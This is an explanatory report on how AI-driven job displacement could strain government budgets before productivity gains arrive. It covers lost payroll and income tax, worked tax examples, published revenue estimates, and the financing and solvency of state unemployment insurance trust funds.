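# State fiscal capacity during rapid automation, before productivity gains arrive

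## What is the timing gap, and which governments face it?

Most governments raise much of their revenue from wages, and most pay benefits to people who lose their jobs. If artificial intelligence (AI) quickly displaced many workers by taking over their tasks, revenue would fall while benefit spending rose. AI may also make economies richer, and the extra output could in principle cover the shortfall, but it may come years later. The timing gap is the period when automation has cut wage-based revenue and raised benefit spending but has not yet raised output enough to cover both.

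A single layoff shows how the gap opens. Suppose an office worker in an American state with an income tax earns $1,200 a week processing insurance claims until her employer gives the work to software. Until her last payday, the employer sends the federal government 15.3 percent of her wage, about $184 a week, in payroll taxes, which fund Social Security (public pensions) and Medicare (health insurance for older people). Half of that comes from her pay and half from the firm. The employer also withholds federal and state income tax, and pays a small tax into the state's unemployment insurance (UI) trust fund, which pays unemployment benefits.

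After the layoff she files for unemployment benefits. These differ by state, but *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?* (Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner, 2026) puts the general level at about half the former wage, up to a cap, for 26 weeks. She would get at most $600 a week, or $15,600 in all, and less in a state with a low cap.

| Account | What stops, and when | What starts, and when |
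|---|---|---|
| Federal government | Payroll tax and federal income tax, from the next pay period | Food aid (the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program, or SNAP) and the federal share of Medicaid, the health insurance program for people with low incomes. Both start within weeks of an application, but only once household income is low enough |
| State budget | State income tax, from the next pay period; sales tax, over the following months, as her household spends less | The state's share of Medicaid, on the same condition |
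| UI trust fund | The employer's UI tax on her wages, at once or from the next January, because the tax covers only the first slice of each year's pay | Weekly unemployment benefits, usually two or three weeks after she files |

Some of these dates can shift. Severance pay counts as wages, so a generous package can delay the loss of revenue by months. Job loss can also lead to a tax refund, because employers withhold income tax as if the worker will earn the same wage all year. Someone who loses a job in July and stays out of work has usually overpaid by December, and the Treasury and the state owe her a refund the next spring. If she finds a similar job within two months, nearly all of the flows reverse. They become a fiscal problem when many people lose work at the same time and many of them don't find another job soon.

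### Three clocks

The timing gap exists because revenue falls within a pay period and benefit spending rises within weeks, while extra output may take years to arrive.

The output clock is the least obvious of the three. When the software first takes over, the insurer processes the same number of claims as before, so the country's output doesn't rise. The $1,200 now goes partly to the software vendor and partly to the insurer's shareholders, and customers may get a little through lower premiums. Output grows only when somebody produces more, for example when the worker does useful work elsewhere or cheaper claims handling lets the insurer sell more policies. That takes job searches, retraining and new investment, and economists disagree about whether these will happen faster with AI than they did with earlier technologies.

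Governments still tax the money redirected from wages, for instance through corporate income tax on higher profits, but generally later and at a lower rate than they taxed the wages. The United States is badly placed for this shift because labor provides about three quarters of federal tax revenue, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026).

The gap in any one year is the wage-based revenue lost, plus the added spending on benefits, minus new revenue from higher profits and output. It can stay open because output grows slowly or because output grows in a form that current tax law barely reaches. In the second case, the gap can persist even after the expected productivity gains arrive.

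The speed of job losses matters as much as their total number. Dynan and her co-authors point out that if demand for a skill fades gradually, some workers who have it retire and new workers choose other fields, so employers lay off fewer people. An occupation that shrinks by half over twenty years might cost the UI trust funds very little. If it shrank that much in two years, most of the displaced workers would file claims at about the same time.

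### Automatic stabilizers and fiscal capacity

No legislature has to vote for any of these changes. Tax law takes a percentage of wages, so revenue drops when wages do, and benefit law covers everyone who meets its conditions, so spending rises when more people meet them. Economists call these taxes and benefits automatic stabilizers, because they leave more money with households just as the economy weakens, and household spending then falls less than it otherwise would. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget estimates for Congress, counts UI, Medicaid and SNAP on the spending side. According to CBO's *Effects of Automatic Stabilizers on the Federal Budget*, the stabilizers added an average of 0.4 percent of potential gross domestic product (GDP) a year to federal deficits between 1974 and 2023, mainly because of seven recessions. (GDP is a country's yearly output; potential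 GDP is what it could sustainably produce with its labor and capital in full use.)

Stabilizers help only if the government can afford to let them run. This depends on its fiscal capacity, which is its ability to use taxes, reserves and borrowing to keep funding its commitments through a shock. A government with little fiscal capacity can't keep paying benefits and accept lower revenue until output grows, so it has to cut spending or raise taxes sooner.

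### Who can borrow

The federal government can wait for productivity gains because it can run a deficit. When revenue falls short, the Treasury can sell more bonds, and Congress does not have to close the shortfall that year. The constraint is interest on a debt that is already large. CBO projected a deficit of $1.9 trillion for fiscal year 2026 and a rise in federal debt from about 101 percent of GDP in 2026 to 120 percent in 2036. These projections assume no wave of job displacement, so borrowing to respond to one would add to them.

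States are in a different position. Nearly all of them have rules, in their constitutions or statutes, that require a balanced operating budget, which is the budget for the year's running costs: schools, Medicaid, prisons, salaries. States do borrow, but mostly to build things. As Dynan and colleagues put it, the rules hold operating budgets close to balance and keep borrowing roughly in line with capital investment. (Unemployment benefits are an exception, since a state whose UI trust fund runs out can borrow from the federal government to keep paying them.)

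Suppose several thousand insurance workers in one state lose their jobs in the same quarter. The federal government loses far more tax revenue than the state does, because its taxes on wages are higher, but it doesn't have to change any of its programs. The state loses less but has to respond almost at once. It can draw on its rainy day fund, the general reserve that most states keep for such shortfalls, and when that runs low it must cut spending or raise taxes. If it lays off teachers and road crews, they also stop paying taxes and start claiming benefits. The state's response then takes money out of the local economy while the federal stabilizers put money in.

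The size of the shock depends on what a state taxes. The Pew Charitable Trusts counts 44 states that tax personal income in some form and 45 with a general sales tax. Income tax collections follow the job market and the stock market, while sales tax collections follow consumer spending. Layoffs would reduce revenue more slowly in a state that relies on sales tax, because unemployed people keep spending their savings and benefits. A state with many wealthy investors might gain revenue for a while. California's tax collections grew strongly in the 2026 fiscal year, which Pew attributes partly to the AI boom.

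Most states would enter the timing gap without strong finances. In the last quarter of 2025, total state tax revenue was 2.2 percent below its 15-year trend after inflation, and 39 states were below their own trends. Many states report that recurring revenue does not cover recurring spending, and some have frozen hiring or drawn on reserves. Through May 2026, 40 states had collected more than their budgets assumed, but Pew warns that beating a cautious forecast does not make a budget sustainable. States' difficulties so far come from recent tax cuts, pay raises and the end of pandemic aid, and AI layoffs have played no visible part.

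Any national government that taxes wages and supports the unemployed faces the same problem. Many rich countries reduce it with a value-added tax, a broad tax on consumption that the United States lacks. When someone loses a job, revenue from this tax falls less than payroll tax revenue, because people spend most of the benefits they receive. Generous benefits make the problem worse by raising the cost of each layoff. Most national governments can borrow to cover the difference, but their borrowing terms vary widely.

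### How the gap differs from a recession

In a recession, households and firms spend less, output falls, and employers lay people off because there is too little for them to do. When spending recovers, many of the jobs come back, tax revenue recovers, and benefit spending drops without any new law. Displacement by automation has no such recovery. An insurer that automates its claims processing has as many claims to process as before, so it has no reason to rehire.

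American unemployment insurance (UI) suits recessions much better than the collapse of an occupation. Twenty-six weeks of benefits can carry a worker through a short slump, but Dynan and colleagues note that people in a collapsing occupation may need longer because they may have to acquire new skills or credentials. When benefits run out, the UI trust fund stops paying even if the worker hasn't found a job. The remaining fiscal gap consists of the lost payroll and income taxes, plus Medicaid and SNAP spending on the households that move on to those programs.

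The standard measures of a downturn could miss much of this. CBO estimates the stabilizers by relating revenue to the output gap (the difference between actual and potential GDP) and benefit spending to the unemployment gap (the difference between actual unemployment and a "noncyclical" rate). That noncyclical rate already includes people whose skills do not match the vacant jobs. In the claims processor's case, GDP has not fallen, so the method implies no loss of revenue, and much of her unemployment would count as noncyclical because it comes from a skills mismatch. The method is sound for separating the business cycle from everything else, but its estimate of the stabilizers could be near zero even while governments were losing taxes and paying benefits.

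Output can rise while jobs disappear. In one scenario by Dynan and colleagues, AI raises unemployment by one percentage point and lowers labor force participation (the share of adults who work or look for work) by another, which leaves about 3 million people out of work at any given time. GDP is still about 5 percent higher after ten years, and after thirty years federal debt is lower than CBO's projections imply by 49 percent of GDP. This result assumes that job losses come at a moderate pace alongside the extra growth and that other workers make up for the lost labor. Dynan and colleagues say that debt would fall by less without the second assumption, and they leave AI's immediate effects out of their analysis. The scenario is a reasonable sketch of where the federal budget might end up, but it is of little use for judging the first few years, when states must balance their budgets.

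### How it differs from taxing an automated economy

There is a separate debate about how governments should raise money if wages become a permanently smaller part of the economy. Korinek and Lockwood argue that the main tax burden should move from labor to consumption. (Korinek has an unpaid seat on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, an AI company.) Korinek and Lockwood also suggest that governments might have to tax AI systems' accumulation of resources directly in a more distant case, where those systems run companies by themselves and reinvest nearly everything they earn.

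That question would remain even if every productivity gain arrived on the day of the layoffs. The timing gap is the narrower, earlier problem of how a government pays its bills after the losses arrive and before the gains do, mostly under the tax laws it already has. A tax reform that takes five years to pass could help a lot in the long run without helping a government through the first wave of layoffs. The two problems merge if labor's share of national income never recovers and tax law never changes, because the temporary gap then becomes permanent.

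### The labor market in late 2026

By the end of 2026, the United States had not entered a timing gap on any visible scale. Unemployment was 4.0 percent in November. In the first eleven months of the year, employers blamed AI for about 142,000 of the job cuts they announced, or fewer than one for every thousand people in the labor force. Researchers have found signs that AI is affecting the job market, but mostly through slow hiring.

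The unemployment rate makes the labor market look slightly stronger than it is. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported a loss of 6,000 jobs that month, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000. Unemployment fell only because some 178,000 people left the labor force. A single month proves little, and a month earlier the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026) had shown a gain of 165,000 jobs. But the labor force shrank by a million over the year. That decline matters more to a treasury than the unemployment rate does, because people who stop looking for work pay no payroll tax and are not counted as unemployed.

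The figure for AI cuts comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off employees find work and tallies the layoffs that employers announce. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts from January through November, down 41 percent from the same months of 2025. Employers cited AI for 21 percent of them, according to *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中财网. The figures count planned cuts and rely on employers' stated reasons. Some companies may credit new technology for cuts they would have made anyway, and others may automate without announcing anything.

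Research on hiring gives a larger and less certain number. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, two labor market research groups, found 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than growth between 2005 and 2019 would have predicted, mostly because employers hired fewer people rather than laying workers off. The researchers caution that higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring boom may explain part of the shortfall, so it is better read as an upper limit on AI's effect than as an estimate of it. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, finds a similar pattern. Since late 2022, unemployment has risen more in occupations whose tasks AI can do, because people there take longer to find new jobs, not because more of them lose jobs. Using federal survey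 data, *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no significant rise in unemployment in the summer of 2026 among recent graduates, whom many expected to suffer first.

Slow hiring would also open the gap, but less visibly than mass layoffs. A graduate who never gets a first job usually has no earnings record and so cannot claim unemployment benefits. The state loses tax revenue, but its UI trust fund pays nothing. An experienced worker who searches for nine months instead of three draws the full 26 weeks of benefits and pays no tax on wages until the search ends.

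## How much tax revenue goes when wages go?

The federal government collected about $4.9 trillion in 2024. Individual income tax brought in about 49 percent of it and payroll taxes about 36 percent, according to Global Government Forum's *AI’s displacement of workers necessitates ‘ambitious fiscal innovation’, says US think tank*, which takes the shares from a congressional overview of the tax system. Most of the other 15 percent was corporate income tax, and the rest came from customs duties, excise taxes and estate taxes.

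Estimates of how much of this money comes from labor differ by almost twenty percentage points. Price and Suresh (2026), in *Federal Revenue When AI Replaces Labor*, a study for the research organization RAND, put it at 84 percent. Wenger (2026), in *If AI Takes the Jobs, Who Will Pay the Taxes?*, a RAND brief published three months later, puts it at two thirds. Korinek and Lockwood, as summarized by Global Government Forum, estimate about three quarters.

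The disagreement is about the individual income tax, which people pay not only on wages but also on interest, dividends, capital gains, rent, withdrawals from retirement accounts, and the profits of partnerships and many smaller companies, which pass their profits to their owners untaxed. The 84 percent figure counts the whole tax as a tax on labor. If payroll taxes supply 36 percent of revenue, the three-quarters figure implies that about 80 percent of individual income tax falls on labor, and the two-thirds figure implies about 63 percent. The labor share is most open to dispute for owner-run businesses. For example, a dentist's profit from her own practice is partly pay for her work and partly a return on her equipment, and her tax return doesn't separate the two.

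The two lower figures are the better guide to the timing gap because they come closer to the tax that stops when wages stop. Retirees' withdrawals and investors' dividends continue after a layoff, and so does the tax on them.

### One salary, three destinations

These shares measure the revenue at risk. The actual loss is smaller if the government can tax the employer's saving somewhere else.

An unmarried worker who earns $100,000 in 2026 and claims the standard deduction owes about $13,170 in federal income tax. Payroll taxes, counting both her half and the employer's, add $15,300, for a total of $28,470. The job costs the employer $107,650, which is her salary plus its half of the payroll tax, so the effective tax rate is 26.4 percent of the job's cost. If the employer gives her work to software, it saves the whole $107,650.

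If the software costs almost nothing to run, the saving becomes profit. The company owes 21 percent of that profit, or $22,610, in corporate income tax, which leaves the federal government $5,860 short that year. Shareholders owe more tax later, when they receive dividends or sell their shares at a gain. The top rate on long-term gains is 23.8 percent, but Dynan and colleagues put the effective rate at only about 9 percent. Owners can postpone the tax for years by not selling, and heirs owe nothing on gains that built up before the owner died. At 9 percent, the $85,040 left after corporate tax yields another $7,650. The total, $30,260, is slightly more than the government collected on the salary. So if the company pays the full corporate rate, replacing a $100,000 worker costs the federal government very little in the long run, and the main problem is that the revenue arrives later.

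Many companies would pay less than the full rate. For new investments that earn just enough to cover their financing, CBO estimates a tax of around 6 percent on equipment and 21 percent on buildings. Dynan and colleagues use 10 percent as a rough average. For existing assets and unusually high profits they use 28 percent, which is the corporate tax plus 9 percent of what remains. They assume that half of AI income will be taxed at 10 percent and half at 28 percent, which gives 19 percent, and then cut that to 15 percent to allow for evasion. The result depends on the even split, which is a guess. At 15 percent, the tax on the $107,650 is $16,150, so the government loses $12,320, or 43 percent of the tax it used to collect.

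The employer might have to pay the whole saving to an AI vendor. It deducts the fee as a business expense, so its taxable profit stays the same, and the tax revenue now depends on what the vendor does with the money. An American vendor might keep 30 percent of the fee as taxable profit, spend 30 percent on wages in the United States (its own staff's and its suppliers') and spend 40 percent on imported chips and other foreign inputs. The profit would yield $6,780 in corporate tax, and the wages would yield $8,540 if their effective rate is also 26.4 percent. The government would then collect $15,320, a little more than half of what it collected before. A vendor that spends everything it earns on research and data centers may have no taxable profit for years. Others can book their profits abroad, and Price and Suresh recommend that Congress close off one common method, moving intellectual property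 to a foreign subsidiary. If the vendor is a foreign company that does all the work abroad, the fee may yield no federal tax.

Competition could also force the employer to pass the saving on to its customers. The company's profit then does not rise, and households owe no federal tax on the money they save when their insurance gets cheaper. The government loses the full $28,470 until households spend that money on something else and the spending leads to new production, which generates new wages and profits. A country with a value-added tax would collect some revenue from those purchases. If the customers are businesses, the saving raises their profits, which are subject to corporate tax.

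| Where the $107,650 goes | Federal tax collected | Change from $28,470 |
|---|---|---|
| Company profit, corporate tax only | $22,610 | −$5,860 |
| Company profit, plus shareholders' tax in later years | $30,260 | +$1,790 |
| Company profit, at Dynan and colleagues' 15 percent | $16,150 | −$12,320 |
| American AI vendor | $15,320 | −$13,150 |
| Foreign AI vendor | $0 | −$28,470 |
| Lower prices for households | $0 at first | −$28,470 |

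A state with a 5 percent income tax would lose up to $5,000 on the same salary. It could recover part of that through its corporate tax if the employer kept the saving as profit. If the employer instead paid the money to a vendor in another state, the first state could generally tax only the part of the vendor's profit that its rules assign to sales within its borders. At the 30 percent margin above, that tax would be at most about $1,600.

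### Why the highest salaries matter most

Federal income tax rates rise with income, so the revenue lost depends heavily on who loses their job. The next table applies the same 2026 rules to three single workers. Its last column shows what the company would owe if it kept the whole cost of the job as profit and paid the full 21 percent corporate tax rate.

| Salary | Income tax | Payroll taxes | Total | Share of the job's cost | Corporate tax on the saving |
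|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 | $2,620 | $6,120 | $8,740 | 20% | $9,040 |
| $100,000 | $13,170 | $15,300 | $28,470 | 26% | $22,610 |
| $500,000 | $138,130 | $40,080 | $178,210 | 34% | $108,920 |

Five workers earning $100,000 each pay $65,850 in income tax between them, less than half the $138,130 paid by one worker earning $500,000. Replacing the $40,000 worker would slightly raise federal revenue if the company paid the full corporate rate. Dynan and colleagues similarly argue that if the displaced workers are mostly low-paid, their average income tax rate may be close to or below the rate on capital, and the shift from wages to profits may reduce revenue only a little.

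Both RAND publications predict that AI will replace well-paid people. Price and Suresh argue that losing highly paid office jobs would have an outsize effect on revenue, because so much income goes to the people who hold them. Wenger writes that AI would hit lawyers, analysts, software developers and financial professionals hardest.

Payroll taxes follow a different pattern, because the 12.4 percent that funds Social Security applies only to the first $184,500 of a worker's pay in 2026. Medicare's 2.9 percent has no such limit, and high earners pay an extra 0.9 percent on wages above $200,000. One $500,000 job therefore brings in $40,080 in payroll taxes, while five $100,000 jobs bring in $76,500. Social Security loses the same revenue when an executive earning $500,000 is laid off as when a manager earning $184,500 is. Layoffs among top earners would mostly reduce the income tax that pays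 for general government, while layoffs among middle earners would do relatively more to reduce revenue for the Social Security and Medicare funds.

The cap also limits what Social Security gains when AI raises the pay of people who keep their jobs. Dynan and colleagues note that if income shifts toward the top, income tax revenue rises, but payroll tax revenue falls because more of the country's earnings lie above the cap.

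### RAND's four scenarios

Price and Suresh asked whether displaced workers find new jobs, and whether AI companies charge monopoly prices or sell at cost, which affects who gets the saving on wages. They ran the four resulting scenarios for an extreme case, in which AI replaces all human labor, and for a transitional case, in which it displaces 10 percent of the workforce. Wenger says the RAND team used its budget model to estimate income, payroll and corporate tax receipts under each set of assumptions.

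If AI companies have monopoly power, most of the replaced wages become business profits. Price and Suresh found that the extra corporate tax would not make up for the lost taxes on labor, and that the corporate rate would have to roughly double to match the rates on labor. Doubling the 21 percent rate would take it to about 42 percent, more than the salaries in the table above require. Before any tax on shareholders, the break-even corporate rate is about 26 percent for the $100,000 job and about 34 percent for the $500,000 job. A 42 percent rate makes sense for the last dollars of the highest salaries, which are taxed at 37 percent for income tax and 3.8 percent for Medicare, or if companies actually pay far less than 21 percent.

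If AI is cheap and anyone can use it, the result may be worse for the government. Firms that sell AI-made services at little or no margin could undercut existing businesses, leaving few profits to tax. Prices might fall across the economy. Price and Suresh warn that GDP measured in dollars, and federal revenue with it, could then shrink even if the country produced as much as before. Falling prices would also make federal debt harder to repay, because it is fixed in dollars. Social Security benefits rise with consumer prices, so they would grow more slowly, which would offset some of the strain on the budget.

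Price and Suresh conclude that the fiscal shock would be equivalent to a recession even if displaced workers find new jobs with similar pay. This is the most telling result for the timing gap, because people pay little tax while they search. Households that have lost a salary also buy less, which hurts other businesses and reduces federal and state revenue again. The worked example leaves out this second round of losses.

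If a tenth of labor income disappeared and nothing replaced it, the government would lose roughly a tenth of its taxes on labor. On 2024 revenue, that is about $330 billion a year if taxes on labor supply two thirds of the total, or $370 billion if they supply three quarters. The loss would be larger if the lost jobs paid more than average, and smaller to the extent that the lost wages became taxable profit.

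Wenger forecasts that over the next 15 years AI could displace 10 to 15 percent of the hours Americans work. Spread evenly, that is 0.7 to 1 percent of hours a year.

To reduce the risk, Price and Suresh recommend that Congress rely more on corporate and excise taxes, whereas *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) puts consumption taxes first.

### Growth with a smaller labor share

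RAND's scenarios focus on the revenue government loses. In July 2026, John Iselin and Ryan Nunn of the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research center, estimated how much it might gain if AI also made the economy grow faster. In their rapid-growth scenario, GDP grows by 3.3 percent a year and the labor share, the part of national income paid to workers, falls. Federal revenue in 2030 is then up to $216 billion (3.3 percent) higher than CBO projects, according to TaxProf Blog's *How Potential AI Futures Would Play Out in the Current Tax System*. With slow AI growth, revenue in 2030 hardly changes.

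CBO expects a deficit of $2.2 trillion that year, about ten times the gain, according to Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem*. Axios attributes the modest gain to lower top federal tax rates on capital, which are 21 percent on company profits and 23.8 percent on long-term capital gains, compared with 37 percent on wages. Shareholders also hold many of their assets in retirement accounts and charitable endowments, which largely escape the tax on gains.

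Iselin and Nunn estimate that the revenue gain would be about twice as large if labor and capital kept their 2026 shares of income. The fall in the labor share therefore reduces revenue by about as much as the $216 billion gain that remains. If the labor share fell on schedule but the extra growth had not started by 2030, revenue would be below CBO's projection by something approaching $200 billion. That is an inference from the Yale figures, not a scenario that Iselin and Nunn modeled, and it is approximate because a smaller economy would have less income to shift. They also caution that changes in pay inequality among workers could raise or lower revenue, because income tax revenue rises with inequality.

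The same effect appears over thirty years. In one scenario from Dynan and colleagues, productivity grows one percentage point faster each year than CBO expects, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Federal debt ends up lower than projected by 49 percent of GDP. If the same extra income went to the richest fifth of households as both wages and capital income, debt would be lower by 94 percent of GDP, and the difference is due entirely to tax rates.

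Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash (2026) reach a compatible conclusion with a different model in *Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* They found that an exceptionally large productivity boost could cut the annual deficit from roughly 6 percent of GDP to 2 percent within ten years, but that five side effects, including the shift of income from labor to capital, could offset more than half of that gain. The libertarian magazine *Reason* (2026) estimates at most $1 trillion a year in new net revenue by 2036 in an optimistic scenario. All of these estimates concern the 2030s or later, but the first wave of displaced workers would need benefits before then.

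### How far would the labor share have to fall?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that promotes faster adoption of technology, thinks the concern is overblown. *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income* uses a simple model that starts with a labor share of 57 percent and federal revenue of about $4.7 trillion. The economy grows at its average pace of the past two decades, which would lift revenue to about $4.9 trillion the next year. ITIF then lowers the labor share one percentage point at a time, subtracting 17 percent of the lost labor income from revenue, until revenue falls below its starting level. That happens at a labor share of roughly 52 percent, a drop of about five points in a single year.

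GDP was about $27.7 trillion in 2023 and grew by about 4.5 percent a year over those two decades, including inflation. At that rate, one point of labor share in the following year is worth about $290 billion of labor income and $49 billion of tax. Growth alone adds about $210 billion of revenue, enough to offset a fall of a little over four points. A five-point fall would leave revenue below its 2023 level.

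ITIF also notes that revenue would pass its old level a year later unless the labor share kept falling. To hold revenue down for ten years, the share would have to sink to about 21 percent. The labor share has fallen by an average of 0.1 percent a year over 73 years and has mostly stayed between 57 and 64 percent. ITIF expects displaced workers to move into new occupations, as they did after earlier waves of technology.

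ITIF's model counts the tax lost on wages but not the tax gained on the profits that replace them, so it overstates the revenue loss and weakens ITIF's own case. If the lost wages had been taxed at 25.9 percent, the average rate for the richest fifth of households, and the new profits were taxed at the 15 percent that Dynan and colleagues assume, the government would lose about 11 cents on each dollar that shifted from wages to profits. The labor share would then have to fall by about seven percentage points in a year, rather than five, to reduce revenue.

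The result depends much more on the growth assumption. During the timing gap, the extra output has not yet arrived, and heavy job losses could also reduce spending and slow ordinary growth. If nominal GDP grew by only 2 percent, about the usual rate of inflation, growth would add about $94 billion of revenue, and a two-point fall in the labor share would cancel that gain. If nominal GDP did not grow at all, any fall in the labor share would reduce revenue.

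ITIF also compares revenue with the previous year's, but governments don't plan that way. CBO's deficit projections already assume that revenue will grow with the economy. By ITIF's method, a five-point drop in the labor share leaves revenue about $245 billion below that trend in the first year, and the shortfall lasts as long as the share stays low. In the second year, when the tax base recovers in ITIF's model, revenue is still about that far below trend. Prices and the number of retirees have also risen, so the same revenue pays for less.

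The model does not include spending. Unemployment benefits, Medicaid and food aid would grow while revenue stagnated, so a budget can deteriorate badly even in a year when revenue does not fall.

If a tenth of workers lost their jobs, as in RAND's 10 percent case, the labor share would drop from 57 to about 51 percent, assuming that they had earned average pay and found no other work, and that output did not change. That drop would cross ITIF's threshold if it happened within a year. Losing 10 to 15 percent of work hours over 15 years, as Wenger forecasts, would lower the share by only 0.4 to 0.6 points a year, assuming that pay fell in proportion to hours and nobody found other work. Revenue would keep growing, as ITIF says, but after ten years it would be roughly $190 billion to $280 billion a year below trend, measured against an economy of today's size.

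ITIF is right that federal revenue is unlikely to fall outright unless displacement is very fast, and its historical evidence on the labor share is good. But its model gives little reason to think the gap between revenue and commitments would stay small.

### Revenue that arrives early

A tax based on share prices could bring in revenue before AI has raised output, because share prices depend on the profits investors expect and can jump as soon as those expectations change.

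Suppose a company earns $10 a share each year and investors want an 8 percent return. If they expect $10 a year forever, they will pay $125 a share. Then they become convinced that AI will raise the profit to $15 a year from the sixth year on. Five years of $10 are worth about $40 today, and the later stream of $15 is worth about $128, so the price rises at once to about $168, although the company's output and earnings haven't changed. A shareholder who bought at $125 and sells now has a gain of about $43 and, at the top rate of 23.8 percent, owes about $10 in tax. The corporate tax on the extra profit will be about $1 a share each year, starting in the sixth year.

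Investors owe capital gains tax only if they sell, as Fortune (2026) notes, and they choose when to sell. Much of the gain never becomes taxable, because it builds up in retirement accounts and endowments or passes to heirs.

The revenue also depends on prices continuing to rise. In the example, the price jumps by $43 at once, gains only about $20 more over the next five years, and levels off at $187.50 just before the higher profits begin. Once the earlier owners have sold, much less gain is left to tax, and no new gain builds up after the fifth year even if the forecast is exactly right. If investors change their minds soon after the jump and the price returns to $125, the people who bought at $168 lose $43 a share. They can deduct these losses from their other gains and carry any unused losses into later years, which reduces revenue long after the fall. A state budget that relies on rich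 investors' income tax, as California's does, is exposed to these swings.

Property tax is a steadier source of early revenue. Loudoun County, Virginia, lowered residents' tax burdens in 2025, partly because of revenue from its data centers, according to Fortune. That revenue goes to the places that host data centers, which may be far from the offices that lose jobs.

If share prices fell during a wave of layoffs, the government would lose capital gains revenue, but the effect on wage taxes would depend on why prices fell. If AI had disappointed investors, employers would probably also stop replacing people, and the wage taxes this preserved would partly offset the lost capital gains revenue. If competition had instead driven the price of AI down toward its cost, employers would have even more reason to replace workers, and the government would lose capital gains revenue and wage taxes at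 the same time.

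## What happens to unemployment insurance and other benefits in a wave of layoffs?

Layoffs widen the timing gap by raising spending as well as reducing tax revenue. Spending on unemployment insurance (UI) rises first, because laid-off workers can file claims within days. Each state pays benefits from an account it built up in better years. How long that account lasts depends on financing rules designed on the assumption that most laid-off workers will be back at work within months.

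### How states pay for benefits

States fund unemployment benefits with a tax on employers. Employees also contribute in Alaska, New Jersey and Pennsylvania, according to the accounting firm EY (2026). The employer tax applies only to the first part of each worker's yearly pay, called the taxable wage base. Federal law sets the minimum base at $7,000, which Congress last raised in 1983. California and Arkansas still use the minimum, while Hawaii taxes the first $64,500, according to *Outlook for Potential Federal and State Unemployment Insurance Tax Rates in 2026* (2026) by Equifax, which handles unemployment claims for employers.

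With a $7,000 base, an employer pays as much tax on a part-time cashier as on an engineer at the same rate. The employer of the claims processor who earned $1,200 a week would also finish paying tax on her wages by mid-February, so if she lost her job in March, the fund would lose no tax until the next January.

Each employer has its own tax rate. The state keeps an account for the firm, adds the taxes it pays, and subtracts the benefits that its former workers draw. A firm whose account runs down pays a higher rate in later years. This system, called experience rating, discourages layoffs and recovers some of their cost.

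In California, unemployment insurance tax rates for 2026 run from 1.5 to 5.9 percent, and employers whose accounts are below zero pay 6.2 percent. The tax applies only to the first $7,000 of each worker's annual wages, so employers pay between $105 and $434 a year per worker. A worker who draws the state's maximum benefit of $450 a week for 26 weeks costs the fund $11,700, about as much as the top rate raises from one job in 27 years.

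Experience rating works badly when a firm automates, because the firm's tax rate rises but it owes tax on fewer workers. Suppose an insurer employs 1,000 people in California, pays the lowest rate, and replaces 800 of them with software. If all 800 draw full benefits, the fund pays out $9.4 million. The insurer's rate then climbs to 6.2 percent, but it owes tax on only 200 people, so its yearly bill falls from $105,000 to $86,800. A firm that rehires after a slump pays back part of what its layoffs cost, but one that shrinks permanently pays back almost nothing, and the cost falls on the state's other employers.

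The higher rates also come late. California's 2027 rates reflect benefits that former employees drew between July 2025 and June 2026, according to *Employer News* from the state's Employment Development Department. Nationally, trust fund balances began to fall in 2009, but the average employer tax rate did not peak until 2012, according to Equifax. The delay is useful in a recession, when higher taxes would hurt struggling employers, but in a lasting wave of displacement the higher rates would arrive after many of the jobs had gone.

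### How much is enough?

Each state's fund sits in an account at the U.S. Treasury and earns interest. Federal law sets no minimum balance. States are supposed to build up reserves in good years, and the usual test of whether they have done so is the Average High Cost Multiple. The calculation in the U.S. Department of Labor's *State Unemployment Insurance Trust Fund Solvency Report 2026* (2026) has three steps:

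1. Divide the fund's balance by all the wages that employers in the state paid that year. This is the reserve ratio.
2. Take the three years out of the last twenty in which benefits were highest relative to wages, and average those three percentages.
3. Divide the reserve ratio by that average.

Colorado's unemployment insurance fund began 2026 with $1.1 billion, or 0.55 percent of wages. Benefits averaged 1.36 percent of wages in the state's three worst years, so its multiple is 0.55 / 1.36 = 0.40. The fund could therefore pay for a little under five months of a typical bad year if no new taxes came in. Alaska's reserves equal 4.56 percent of wages, and benefits in its worst years averaged 1.86 percent. Its multiple is 4.56 / 1.86 = 2.45, enough for almost two and a half bad years. The recommended minimum multiple before a recession is 1.0.

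The measure has two weaknesses here. First, a state can improve its score by paying less, because the score is based on what the state's own benefits have cost in the past. Second, a score of 1.0 means the fund can cover one bad year. That suits a recession, in which claims surge and then subside. But AI could displace workers for several years in a row, and a fund that met the standard at the start could run out well before the layoffs ended.

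### When the fund runs out

When a state's unemployment insurance (UI) trust fund runs out, the state keeps paying benefits by borrowing from a federal account under Title XII of the Social Security Act. These loans, called Title XII advances, carry interest of about 3.1 percent in 2026. Each day, the Treasury puts any state UI tax revenue left over after benefits toward the loan, so a state can borrow and repay many times within a year.

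A state can borrow without interest if it takes the loan after January 1 and repays it by September 30. It must also have reached a multiple of 1.0 in one of the past five years and kept its UI taxes up since then. Eighteen states qualify in 2026. Colorado last reached 1.0 in 2000 and California in 1990, so neither qualifies.

Federal law bars states from using their UI trust funds to pay interest on federal loans to those funds, so states usually pay it from the general budget or a special charge on employers. California owed $628 million in interest for the 2025 fiscal year. Interest payments are one way an empty trust fund reduces the money available for schools and health care, even though the fund is formally separate from the general budget.

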